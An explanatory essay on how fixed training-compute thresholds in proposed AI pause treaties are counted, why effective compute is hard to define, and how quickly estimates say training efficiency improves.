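# How better training algorithms weaken fixed compute thresholds during an AI pause

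## What a training compute threshold counts and how a pause would use it

A training compute threshold is a legal or treaty limit on the number of arithmetic operations a developer may use to train one AI model. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models above 10^25 operations, and a United States executive order of October 2023, no longer in force, required developers to notify the government about models above 10^26 (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). Under both, crossing the threshold meant reports and safety tests. Proposals to pause frontier AI (the development of the most capable general-purpose models) use the same kind of threshold but ban all training above it.

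### Counting the operations

An AI model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. During a training run, computers feed data through the model, compare its output with the right answer, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this an enormous number of times. Almost all of this work is multiplication and addition. Each multiplication or addition is one floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total over the whole run is the raw compute.

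A threshold on training compute limits the total number of operations, however fast or slowly the developer performs them. The total is easy to confuse with speed because chip makers advertise operations per second. In Heim and Koessler's example, Nvidia's A100 chip can perform 312 trillion operations per second, so one A100 running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. A thousand of them would perform a thousand times as many in the same week.

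Developers can also estimate the total before they switch on a single chip. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Running one token through the model takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so 2 operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice that, another 4. With N parameters and D tokens, the raw compute C is therefore

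C ≈ 6 × N × D.

For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens of text, the estimate is 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12), or 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Doubling the text to 4 trillion tokens would raise it to about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The formula is rough because it leaves out some smaller computations, but it is accurate enough for a threshold that changes by factors of ten. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, N has to count only the parameters in use.

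### Loss, and the law that ties it to compute

Operations matter to a regulator only because they predict something about the finished model. They best predict pretraining loss, the model's average error in predicting text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over every token in a test text. A probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum and a probability of 0.05 adds 3.0, so a lower loss means better predictions. This loss is also called cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, treats perplexity and loss as equivalent measures of progress, since each can be computed from the other.

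If a developer keeps the training method fixed and spends more compute, loss falls along a smooth curve. Researchers call the curve a scaling law, and a common form of it is

L = E + A·C^(-α).

L is the loss and C the raw compute. E is a floor that no amount of compute can lower, because even a perfect model couldn't fully predict text. A and α are positive constants that researchers fit to the results of smaller runs. The curve flattens quickly. If α were 0.1, each tenfold increase in compute would cut the part of the loss above the floor by about a fifth, and halving that part would take about a thousand times the compute.

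This law has two weaknesses. Its constants hold for only one training method and one quality of data, so a developer who improves either gets a different curve. It also predicts loss, which is only indirectly related to the harms people fear. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* calls cross-entropy loss "itself meaningless" until somebody ties it to real-world abilities. Heim and Koessler argue that compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. Each correlation is imperfect, and capabilities sometimes seem to jump while loss falls slowly.

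### Pretraining and post-training

Pretraining is the first and traditionally the largest stage, in which the model learns to predict a huge body of text. Post-training is everything after that. It consists of fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. According to Raschka, post-training lets the model access the knowledge it gained in pretraining. Pretraining loss does not measure the effects of post-training, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, even though models learn to write code and solve science problems in that stage.

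A threshold needs a rule about which training stages count. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining. They argue that the scaling laws describe pretraining compute and that regulators could hardly re-measure a model each time a downstream company fine-tunes it. They add that fine-tuning usually took around 1% of pretraining compute, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. Those shares date from 2024, before the industry turned its attention to reinforcement learning, and are probably now the weakest part of their case. By contrast, one of the AI Act's recitals counts the compute from pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning together.

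### Why a pause would cap operations

Hardly anyone in this debate wants to limit operations for their own sake. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California organisation that has long warned about superintelligent AI, says it would rather limit capabilities directly. But nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it exists, and if it turns out to be dangerous, the ban has already failed. Developers can estimate compute in advance, which also makes it hard to cross the threshold by accident. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) adds that tests for dangerous capabilities find only the dangers that testers thought to look for.

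Outsiders can also check how much compute a training run uses. Large runs need thousands of specialised chips, and a company that rents them out can see how heavily a customer uses them without seeing the customer's code or data. A treaty between rivals needs a measure that can be checked this way, since neither side will want to let the other inspect its models.

Heim and Koessler make most of these points too, but they would not use a threshold the way a pause does. They want it as a first filter to pick out models for closer study, and they argue that a cruder measure should carry milder consequences. An outright ban is among the harshest consequences a regulator can impose. The institute replies that filtering first and testing afterwards works only if the tests come in time. I think the choice is unavoidably a judgement about which error is worse, and anyone who thinks a single bad training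 run could do irreversible harm will accept a crude measure that errs on the low side.

### The running example: a draft treaty with numbers in it

The most detailed proposal is a full draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, who work at the same institute. The United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The draft sets four lines:

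- It bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP, the Strict Threshold.
- It bans post-training above 10^23 FLOP. Any further training of a model that predates the treaty counts as post-training, whatever the developer calls it.
- Runs above 10^22 FLOP, the Monitored Threshold, need advance approval. The developer hands over its code, its data and an estimate of the total, and American and Chinese inspectors on site must both agree in writing.
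- Owners must declare any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and keep it in a facility open to monitoring.

People could keep using existing models, and the treaty body could grant exceptions for things like medical technology and self-driving cars. Under the draft, the compute count is either the actual number of operations or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher. Chips run faster when they handle less precise numbers, but developers couldn't use this to count each low-precision operation as a fraction of one.

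Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses. They set the ban's threshold slightly below the training compute of models that were near the frontier in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. They expect models below the threshold to be safe with the algorithms of that time, and they wanted to leave some room for algorithms to improve. A training run at the limit would cost about a million dollars. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute acknowledges that this is a gamble, because nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take. It expected any such treaty to take one to two years to come into effect, so better algorithms would use up part of the safety margin before the first inspection.

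The post-training limit covers models already in circulation. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had published the parameters of many of them. A treaty cannot recall those files, but it can stop people from substantially improving the models. Hobbyists are unlikely to reach the 10^22 line by accident, and models trained with about that much compute had so far looked harmless. Monitoring runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would also show inspectors whether algorithms were improving despite the treaty.

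The 16-chip line gives inspectors something to look for when enforcing a limit on total training compute. Sixteen H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, assuming they run at half their top speed in a low-precision format. An undeclared cluster that small could pass the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP unnoticed but would struggle to reach the ban at 10^24.

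Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that outsiders can still find most facilities of about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is hiding them, and that detection gets much harder below that size. On the same assumptions about speed, a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in 28 hours, and one of 1,000 would take about 12 days. The ban therefore depends on knowing where the chips are before a run starts, because there would be very little time to stop one in progress.

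### Other proposals, other numbers

Koopmanschap and Barten also compare the limits in other proposals, including *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025). These two proposals also limit the speed of a cluster. About 100 H100s provide 10^17 FLOP per second.

| Proposal | Training banned above | Training licensed or monitored above | Clusters banned above | Clusters licensed or monitored above |
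|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | no limit given | 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | no limit given | no limit given | no limit given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP per second | 10^17 FLOP per second |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP per second | 10^18 FLOP per second |

The second row needs a caution because Al Ramiah and colleagues themselves mention 10^25 as an example of an initial ceiling that triggers "higher scrutiny", which sounds milder than a ban. But the later paper lists the figure as a strict limit, and Koopmanschap worked on both papers.

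The highest compute threshold among the proposed bans is a thousand times the lowest. At the prices Heim and Koessler used in 2024, a training run at the lowest threshold would cost roughly $700,000, and one at the highest would cost $700 million. Proposals that set the same threshold can also differ in how large a cluster they allow. Running at full speed, the largest cluster Aguirre would allow could reach 10^27 FLOP in under four months, while the largest allowed under *A Narrow Path* would need more than three years.

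A compute threshold stays fixed until someone changes it, while the models that can be trained under it keep getting better. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using each year's public training methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025, then compared their scores on fairly easy benchmarks. At a budget of 10^19 FLOP, better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better models 3.7 times. Those runs used a hundred-thousandth of the compute allowed by the Strict Threshold, so the exact factors may not apply at that scale. But the people who wrote the draft treaty assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year, which is why they want to restrict research as well as training. If that rate continued during a pause, a developer who stayed within the 10^24 FLOP limit could, in a little over six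 years, train a model as capable as one that would take 10^27 FLOP today.

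## What effective compute means and where the definition fails

Any claim that training gets three times as efficient each year compares runs that used different methods. The usual unit for this comparison is effective compute, which is the raw compute that a fixed reference method would have needed to reach the same performance. A treaty body could use it to describe a 10^24 FLOP run from 2028 as equivalent to some larger number of 2025 FLOP. The conversion rate depends on choices that people who use the term often don't state.

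### The gain as a function of compute

A training method here means everything except the amount of compute, including the structure of the model, the rule for adjusting its parameters, and the split of the budget between parameters and text. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares an old method with a new one on a single test, such as loss on a fixed text, and defines the compute-equivalent gain as a function f(C). If the old method reaches some level of performance with compute C, the new method reaches the same level with C/f(C). For example, if f(10^22) is 4, the new method needs only 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP to match an old run of 10^22 FLOP. A value below 1 means that the new method is worse.

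Other researchers usually quote a single number. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, divide the compute of a baseline model by the compute of a more efficient model that performs equally well. Gundlach and colleagues use the same ratio but let it vary with C, and they use "multiplier" only for its value at a given C.

Effective compute comes from running the definition backwards. A developer spends raw compute R on the new method. The effective compute of that run is the C for which C/f(C) equals R, or

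C = R × f(C).

If f is 3 at every scale, a run at the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP has an effective compute of 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If f varies with scale, C appears on both sides of the equation, and we have to solve for it. In practice, that means finding the point where the old method's loss curve reaches the new model's loss.

Gundlach and colleagues fitted curves that make this concrete. Their old method is the LSTM, a design that reads text one token at a time and was standard before 2017. Their new one is the Transformer, which handles all the tokens of a passage at once and underlies today's language models. They trained small models of both kinds and found that loss above a floor of 1.9 followed 39.7 × C^(-0.067) for the LSTM and 86.2 × C^(-0.093) for the Transformer. The calculation then goes as follows:

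1. Train a Transformer with 10^16 FLOP. Its loss above the floor is 86.2 × (10^16)^(-0.093), about 2.8.
2. Find the C at which 39.7 × C^(-0.067) is also 2.8. It is about 1.5 × 10^17.
3. The run's effective compute, with the LSTM as the reference method, is therefore 1.5 × 10^17 FLOP, and the gain is 15.

The published constants are rounded, so the 15 could easily be a few points out.

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) make effective compute depend on the year of the training run. They multiply the parameters N and the training tokens D by factors that grow exponentially with the years since a reference year, then put the results into C ≈ 6ND. Effective compute is therefore raw compute times e^(g(Y − Y0)), where Y is the year of the run, Y0 the reference year and g the sum of the two growth rates. Every run in a given year gets the same multiplier,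 whatever its size. This assumption makes the formula easy to write into a schedule, but Gundlach and colleagues dispute it.

### Four things people mistake for it

*Training Compute Thresholds: Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the price of a FLOP falls about 1.35-fold a year as chips get cheaper. This changes neither raw nor effective compute unless the developer spends the savings on a longer run, and a cap on operations still applies to that longer run.

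Developers also learn to keep their chips busier. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of models, calculates raw compute with a formula from the EU's guidelines, which multiplies the number of chips by the running time, each chip's peak speed, and the share of that speed the run achieves. The share was about 0.85 in one stage of training and 0.35 in another. At the higher share, the same chips would perform 2.4 times as many operations in a week, and again the cap would count them all. FlashAttention, a way of arranging part of a Transformer's arithmetic, saves time and energy without changing the number of operations, so its gain measured in FLOP is a factor of 1, or no gain.

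Some published figures combine gains from better training methods with gains from better use of hardware, though only the former matter for a treaty that counts operations. For example, Sanderson and colleagues give the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 a gain of about 11 over Meta's Llama 3.1 by dividing 30.84 million chip-hours by 2.79 million. They acknowledge that the chips differed and that other things confound the comparison. *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training*, a post on the forum LessWrong from about 2024, separates the two kinds of gain. It estimates, very roughly, that matching OpenAI's GPT-3 took 170 times fewer operations than in 2020 but over 400 times less hardware, after adjusting for faster chips. Fuller use of the chips and less precise number formats account for the difference.

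A model can also do more computation each time it answers a question, for instance by reasoning at length first. This raises its score without adding to its training compute. Anyone who compares a new model that reasons at length with an old one that answers quickly will mistake the gain from this extra computation for an improvement in the training method. Erben and colleagues exclude such computation from thresholds aimed at developers, unless the developer runs it as part of training.

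Effective compute is also easy to confuse with capability, but it is measured in FLOP, and under the scaling law performance improves far more slowly than compute grows. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) therefore separately estimates the fall in compute needed for a fixed level of capability and the rise in capability at a fixed compute budget. It estimates the second trend by comparing models whose raw compute lies within a factor of √2 of a chosen value. This trend is closer to the concern of a pause's designers, who want to know what somebody could build with 10^24 FLOP. To answer that from a threefold gain in effective compute, they would also need to know what the reference method can do with three times the compute.

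### The gain can grow with scale

A Transformer trained with 10^18 FLOP, a hundred times the compute in the worked example, has a loss about 1.83 above the floor, and the LSTM would need roughly 9 × 10^19 FLOP to match it. The gain has risen from 15 to about 90. Raw compute grew a hundredfold and effective compute about six hundredfold, although the method didn't change. On these curves f(C) is approximately 0.00024 × C^0.28, so the multiplier depends on the scale at which it is measured.

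Even a gain quoted at a specific compute scale is ambiguous unless it is clear which algorithm used that much compute. The Transformer's gain over the LSTM "at 10^18 FLOP" is about 90 if the Transformer used 10^18 FLOP, and about 26 if the LSTM did.

On a plot with logarithmic axes, each method's loss above the floor is a straight line whose slope is its exponent. Two methods with equal exponents give parallel lines, so a single number describes the horizontal distance between them. Most of the smaller improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested behave this way. The LSTM and the Transformer have different exponents, so their lines spread apart.

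The gain from a better training method can also grow with compute when the model's structure stays the same. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI published a rule, known as Kaplan scaling, for dividing a compute budget between a larger model and more text. In 2022, a DeepMind team found that the rule gave too little to text, and developers now call the corrected version Chinchilla scaling. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for the gain from switching. For a run that used the old rule, the formula gives a gain of about 1.2 times at 10^20 FLOP, 3.7 times at 1.3 × 10^22, and about 18 times at the treaty's limit of 10^24. An inspector who measured the gain only at 10^20 FLOP would therefore greatly underestimate it at the limit.

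Some methods start with a compute multiplier below 1. Sanderson and colleagues call an advance compute-dependent if it helps little or does harm in small runs but helps in large ones. In their experiments, such methods hurt the smaller models and had roughly no net effect on the larger ones. Researchers are still finding methods whose gains grow with scale. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues report in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) that enlarging the model during training changes the scaling exponent. Their 7.4-billion-parameter model matched a 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 on a set of benchmarks with about a twentieth of the compute, and the advantage increased with scale.

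The historical record doesn't rule out a constant gain. Ho and colleagues tried versions of their model in which the exponents could change, and these fitted past results nearly as well as the version they chose. But choosing the wrong version matters a great deal for a pause. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme case in which better algorithms multiply compute only until the multiplier equals the compute. With compute fixed at T, capability can then never exceed T squared, however much the algorithms improve, whereas the ordinary formula, algorithms times compute, has no such ceiling.

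### The rate depends on the reference method

Gundlach and colleagues consider a hypothetical in which developers build a new model every year with the same recipe and a steadily growing compute budget. Each model is a mixture-of-experts Transformer, in which a router sends each token to only a few specialised parts of the network. The models' compute-equivalent gain, a measure of efficiency, grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays at 2 relative to a dense Transformer, which uses all its parameters on every token.

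Both answers are correct. No one in the example invents anything after the first year. The 63% appears because each model is larger than the last and the LSTM falls further behind as scale increases. It seems strange to call that progress in algorithms, and in this example it would stop as soon as a treaty stopped the runs from growing.

The flat factor of 2 may be wrong. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an essay from August 2026, cites one later paper that puts the advantage of mixture-of-experts models at a factor of 7 for runs of 10^22 FLOP, and another that puts it at 20 for runs of 10^20 FLOP. In both papers the advantage increases with compute, so the series would show some growth against a dense Transformer too. Even so, there is always a baseline that makes the rate zero, because a series that never changes its recipe has a gain of exactly 1 when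 that recipe is the reference.

For a single run near the treaty's limit, the choice of baseline can change the effective compute by several powers of ten, even though the model and its danger stay the same. A modern Transformer trained with 10^24 FLOP has, by definition, an effective compute of 10^24 FLOP when measured against a modern Transformer. Extrapolating the fitted curves far beyond the experiments behind them gives a small multiple of that against a Transformer built with 2017 components, and somewhere around 10^28 FLOP against an LSTM.

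An old reference is well documented and nobody has a commercial reason to hide it, but it inflates effective-compute figures. A recent one is closer to current practice but soon goes out of date. Each time the treaty body replaced the reference, every figure on file would change.

### Two tests can give two rankings

The function f also depends on which measure of performance the two models have to match on. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) fits a curve of accuracy against compute for each of several ways of choosing training text, and treats the multiplier as the horizontal shift between curves. It reports a separate multiplier for each benchmark, because choosing text that resembles a benchmark helps most on that benchmark.

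*Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training* gives the hypothetical example of a developer who adds synthetic training data consisting mostly of computer code. The compute needed to score 50% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, would probably fall by more than the compute needed to score 50% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Another method might halve the compute needed for code but increase the compute needed for general knowledge by 50%. Its efficiency gain would be 2 on HumanEval and 0.67 on MMLU, so a regulator couldn't say whether it was an improvement.

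Averaging over many tests helps somewhat, but somebody still has to choose the tests, their weights and the score to match. The choice of score matters because the gain at an average of 50% may differ from the gain at 90%. Pretraining loss avoids some of these choices because it is one continuous number, but it depends on the test text and on how the developer splits text into tokens. A model that uses longer tokens makes fewer but harder predictions, so its average loss per token isn't comparable with that of a model that uses shorter ones.

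If the old method's performance levels off below the new model's, no amount of compute will let it catch up, and f is undefined. The LessWrong post gives the example of a model that handles images. GPT-3 would never learn to do so at any size, but the post calls it "silly" to conclude that efficiency gains since 2020 have been infinite.

### The critique of "effective FLOP"

Thomas Larsen, an AI forecaster, argued against the term "effective compute" in a short post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. Larsen objects that people who multiply raw compute to account for better methods seldom say which year's methods they take as the baseline, at what scale they measured, or on which benchmark. Larsen found the same gaps in the safety policies of AI developers who relied on the term. Larsen grants that the idea is tempting, because raw compute is an imperfect proxy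 for capability and a multiplier seems to correct for that.

Effective compute can greatly overstate a gain in capability, as one of Larsen's examples shows. If an LSTM's score on some test barely improves with more compute, then at very large scale a switch to Transformers could count as a millionfold increase in effective FLOP even though the two models differ little in what they can do. Larsen prefers to name a benchmark that is cheap to run and require thorough safety tests each time a model's score on it rises by, say, 5%.

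Larsen doesn't want to fall back on actual FLOP either, because better algorithms weaken its link to risk, but concedes that developers can game a benchmark more easily than a count of operations. Effective compute has the same weakness, since a developer could make a model do badly on the chosen test and then report that its effective compute had not risen. In the later *Preliminary analysis of capping pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen supports a limit on pretraining perplexity but calls the measure potentially gameable.

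Larsen's critique is right about how people use the term. Published rates range from 3 to 60 times a year, according to *The Closing Window* (2026), probably in part because researchers measure different things under one name. Even the LessWrong post, which is devoted to estimating effective compute, advises against making it a central concept in regulation for now. But most of Larsen's objections concern missing information, which a treaty can supply.

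### What a treaty would have to fix

A comment below the LessWrong post describes a fair comparison. Choose several levels of loss. For each method, adjust the size and shape of the model and the amount of text until it reaches each level with as few operations as possible. Plot the results, read off the ratio, and claim it only within the range of losses tested. To turn that into a definition with one value, negotiators would have to settle at least these points:

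- The reference method, down to its code, and the effort that goes into tuning it. Gundlach and colleagues warn that better settings might have narrowed the gaps they measured, and they found little earlier work on how best to scale LSTMs. A government that wanted its own runs to look small would ask for a very well-tuned reference.
- The training data. The comment holds the data fixed, and the post's author objects that this hides improvements in data quality. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by a research group that tracks AI trends, suggests that better data may account for most of the measured progress, so a definition that left it out could miss the larger part.
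- The test text and the scoring rule. Loss per character would be safer than loss per token.
- The stages of training that count, and how much computation the model may use to answer during the test.
- A ban on multiplying separate gains together. When Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the gains from individual improvements, they predicted a total of 21.7 over the LSTM. The combined method achieved 7.9.
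- The range of compute for the reference runs, and a rule for extending the curve beyond it.

A pause can prevent inspectors from measuring effective compute directly. If a run uses 10^24 FLOP and its method is three times as efficient as the reference, a direct check would require a reference run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which the treaty forbids. Inspectors would have to extrapolate from smaller runs, where small errors in the scaling exponents lead to large errors in the estimate. Gundlach and colleagues projected a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold at 2023 levels of compute. When they held the curve fixed at 10^16 FLOP and changed the difference between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction, the projection ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold.

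A workable clause might define effective compute as the FLOP that a listed training recipe, run on a listed dataset, would need to match the finished model's loss on a sealed test text. That figure would come from a curve fitted to runs between 10^20 and 10^23 FLOP. The definition gives one value for any model whose loss lies on the curve. A model whose loss fell below the curve's floor would have no value, so the clause would need a default, and the cautious one is to treat the run as over the limit.

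## How fast training is becoming more efficient

People who plan for a pause often assume that training becomes about three times as efficient each year. That figure comes from Ho and colleagues, whose data end in 2023. Other estimates of the yearly gain range from about 1.3 times to about 60 times. The estimates differ partly because the evidence is limited and partly because the researchers measured different things. Some tracked the average developer and others the most efficient one, and some studied training runs a million times smaller than the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP.

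### The baseline of about three times a year

Ho and colleagues gathered more than 400 language models and could use 231 of them. For those they knew the release date, the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D, and the loss on one of three standard test texts. They fitted a scaling law with one term for parameters and one for text,

L = A/N^α + B/D^β,

and let each parameter and each token count for more every year, by a constant percentage. They left out the floor E because their data were too noisy to pin it down. The doubling times then combine as

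1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D.

Better methods double the effective number of parameters in time T_N, the effective amount of text in time T_D, and effective compute in time T_C. If T_N and T_D were both 16.8 months, T_C would be 8.4 months.

The central estimate for T_C, the time it takes for the required training compute to halve, is 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This equals an efficiency gain of 2.7 times a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3 times. The range of 2 to 6 times a year in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is probably this interval, rounded. Image classifiers improved at a similar pace. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a halving of their required compute every 9 months, with an interval of 4 to 25 months.

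Ho and colleagues also estimated the compute-equivalent gain from the Transformer alone. At 10^25 FLOP it was 7.2, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. A gain of 7.2 equals nearly two years of ordinary progress. At 10^22 FLOP the gain was 6.6, only slightly smaller. But in their formula the Transformer lowers the loss by the same percentage at every scale, so the formula could hardly have revealed a gain that rises steeply with compute.

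Ho and colleagues' estimates, compounded from 2014 to 2023, give a total efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold, but they call this extrapolation naive. They did not observe even a 10,000-fold gain anywhere in their data, and they found no compelling evidence that modern methods let an extremely small model match a much larger one.

The annual rate is also less certain than the interval suggests. Developers adopted better methods and spent more compute in the same years, so it is hard to separate the two effects statistically. The fit also assumes that everyone who trained a model in a given year had equally good methods. Anson Ho, the study's first author, wrote for Epoch AI in February 2026 that this assumption is clearly false. Ho relays an argument by the researcher Parker Whitfill that growth might be up to nine times slower than the study found, and calls the argument potentially devastating.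 A later fit to updated data gave the same central figure of about 3 a year but a wider interval, from 1.5 to 64.

### What the experiments account for

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain by testing individual changes. They took a small modern Transformer, put back older versions of its parts one at a time, such as the way it encodes word order or the rule for adjusting its parameters, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2, and all of them together, including the move from the LSTM to the Transformer, reduced it by less than a factor of 10 at this scale. For changes they did not test, published estimates add factors of about 2 for mixture-of-experts models, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying all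 these gains gives about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the missing factor to scale. Their LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times as much to reach the stricter target of 2.5. These models had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. They then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, and estimated a factor of 352 for the switch from the LSTM to an early Transformer. Multiplying this by 3.7 for Chinchilla scaling and about 2.6 for everything else gives a total of 3,360.

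This is still 6.5 times smaller than the earlier figure. It averages about 2.1 times a year from 2012 to 2023 (the first version of the paper, from November 2025, gave 2.23). The two changes whose gains grow with compute make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

The main weakness of the 2023 estimate is that it extrapolates far beyond the experiments. The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the estimate extends a fitted line across five orders of magnitude, and a modest change in the line's slope would change the total by a factor of ten. Ho calls such extrapolation heroic, and also notes that the figure for better data comes from other papers and that the estimate leaves out post-training. The small-scale result, a total below 10, is much more certain because it was measured directly.

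### Would a low cap see smaller gains?

A cap holds the compute budget fixed, so the closest historical parallel is efficiency growth at a single budget. Based on the curves of Gundlach and colleagues, a developer who stayed at 10^16 FLOP from 2012 to 2023 would have become only about 20 times more efficient, a growth factor of 1.3 a year. At 10^18 FLOP, the gain would have been about 155 times, or a factor of 1.6 a year. The 2.1 times yearly rate applies to developers whose budgets grew about fourfold a year, and who therefore gained more from the Transformer with each larger run.

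Compute used in the largest training runs has grown even faster, by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. A cap would end that growth for every developer above it. Rates of efficiency improvement measured on increasingly large runs therefore probably overstate what developers could achieve under a cap.

The draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP, however, is nearly 80 times the 2023 budget in the reconstruction, and developers at that limit already get the full benefit of the Transformer and of Chinchilla scaling. The smaller gains at low budgets matter for methods that nobody has invented yet. Suppose a new method's advantage grew with compute as fast as the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM did. If it made training 10 times as efficient at 10^27 FLOP, it would make training only about 1.4 times as efficient at 10^24. This is an argument for a lower cap,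 but it depends on future improvements resembling the two large ones of the past. Most of the smaller improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested gave about the same gain at every scale.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, gives more direct evidence of progress under a fixed limit. Entrants try to train a language model the size of GPT-2 Small (about 124 million parameters) to a set loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. The model size, data and target loss stay the same, and the organisers have published every record since 2024. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026), Hans Gundlach estimated the operations behind each record and extended the series back to GPT-2 in 2019. The number of operations fell about 30-fold in seven years, or 1.6-fold a year. Including better training data, the reduction was around 300-fold, or 2.2-fold a year.

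Almost all of the time saved since 2024 came from doing fewer operations, and a cap on operations does nothing to slow those gains. Better use of the hardware added only about 10%. The estimated rate could be too high, because entrants tune their methods to one target at one size, and the contest's founder doesn't expect all their tricks to work on larger models. It could also be too low, because the contest excludes the kind of complete redesign that produced the Transformer. For 2019 to 2023, the period both methods cover, the speedrun implies a gain of 6.8 times and the earlier experiments imply 2.9 times.

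### The cheapest model that reaches a given score

A compute cap allows any training method that stays under it, so the most efficient developer matters more than the average one. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) shows how far apart the two can be, using 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. Progress shared by all developers reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024. This is about 3.5 times a year, close to the baseline.

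Among major developers, the smallest training run that reached a modest score of 15%, after correcting for guesses, shrank 50-fold, from about 10^23.1 to 10^21.4 FLOP. A model first reached that score in January 2023, so the drop took at most two and a quarter years, which is an average factor of at least 5.7 per year. With small developers included, the drop was close to 8,000-fold.

The difference comes from who is training and from luck. At equal compute and in the same period, the most efficient developer was about 60 times as efficient as the typical small one. Even within a single company, a model near the top of the range was 41 times as efficient as one near the bottom. Searching for the smallest run that reaches a given score selects the most favourable cases, including specialised models and models whose compute has been underestimated. These are also the models a treaty body would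 worry about. However, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of the best models' performance to compute, so a cap would still hold back anyone trying to match those models with average methods.

The highest well-known estimate of catch-up progress, the fall in compute needed to match what the frontier has already done, comes from Aaron Scher, who also worked on the draft treaty at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models from 2023 to 2025 and a combined score from ten benchmarks. The method is simple:

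1. Choose a level on the combined score.
2. List each model that reached it with less training compute than any model before.
3. Fit a line through those models, with time on one axis and the logarithm of compute on the other. Its slope gives the annual rate for that level.
4. Repeat for other levels and average the slopes.

Scher weighted the levels by how much evidence each had and got a mean efficiency gain of 57 times a year. The median was 16. As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B appeared seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute, a pace of 40 times a year. Scher's overall estimate was more cautious than the paper's title, at 20 times a year with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

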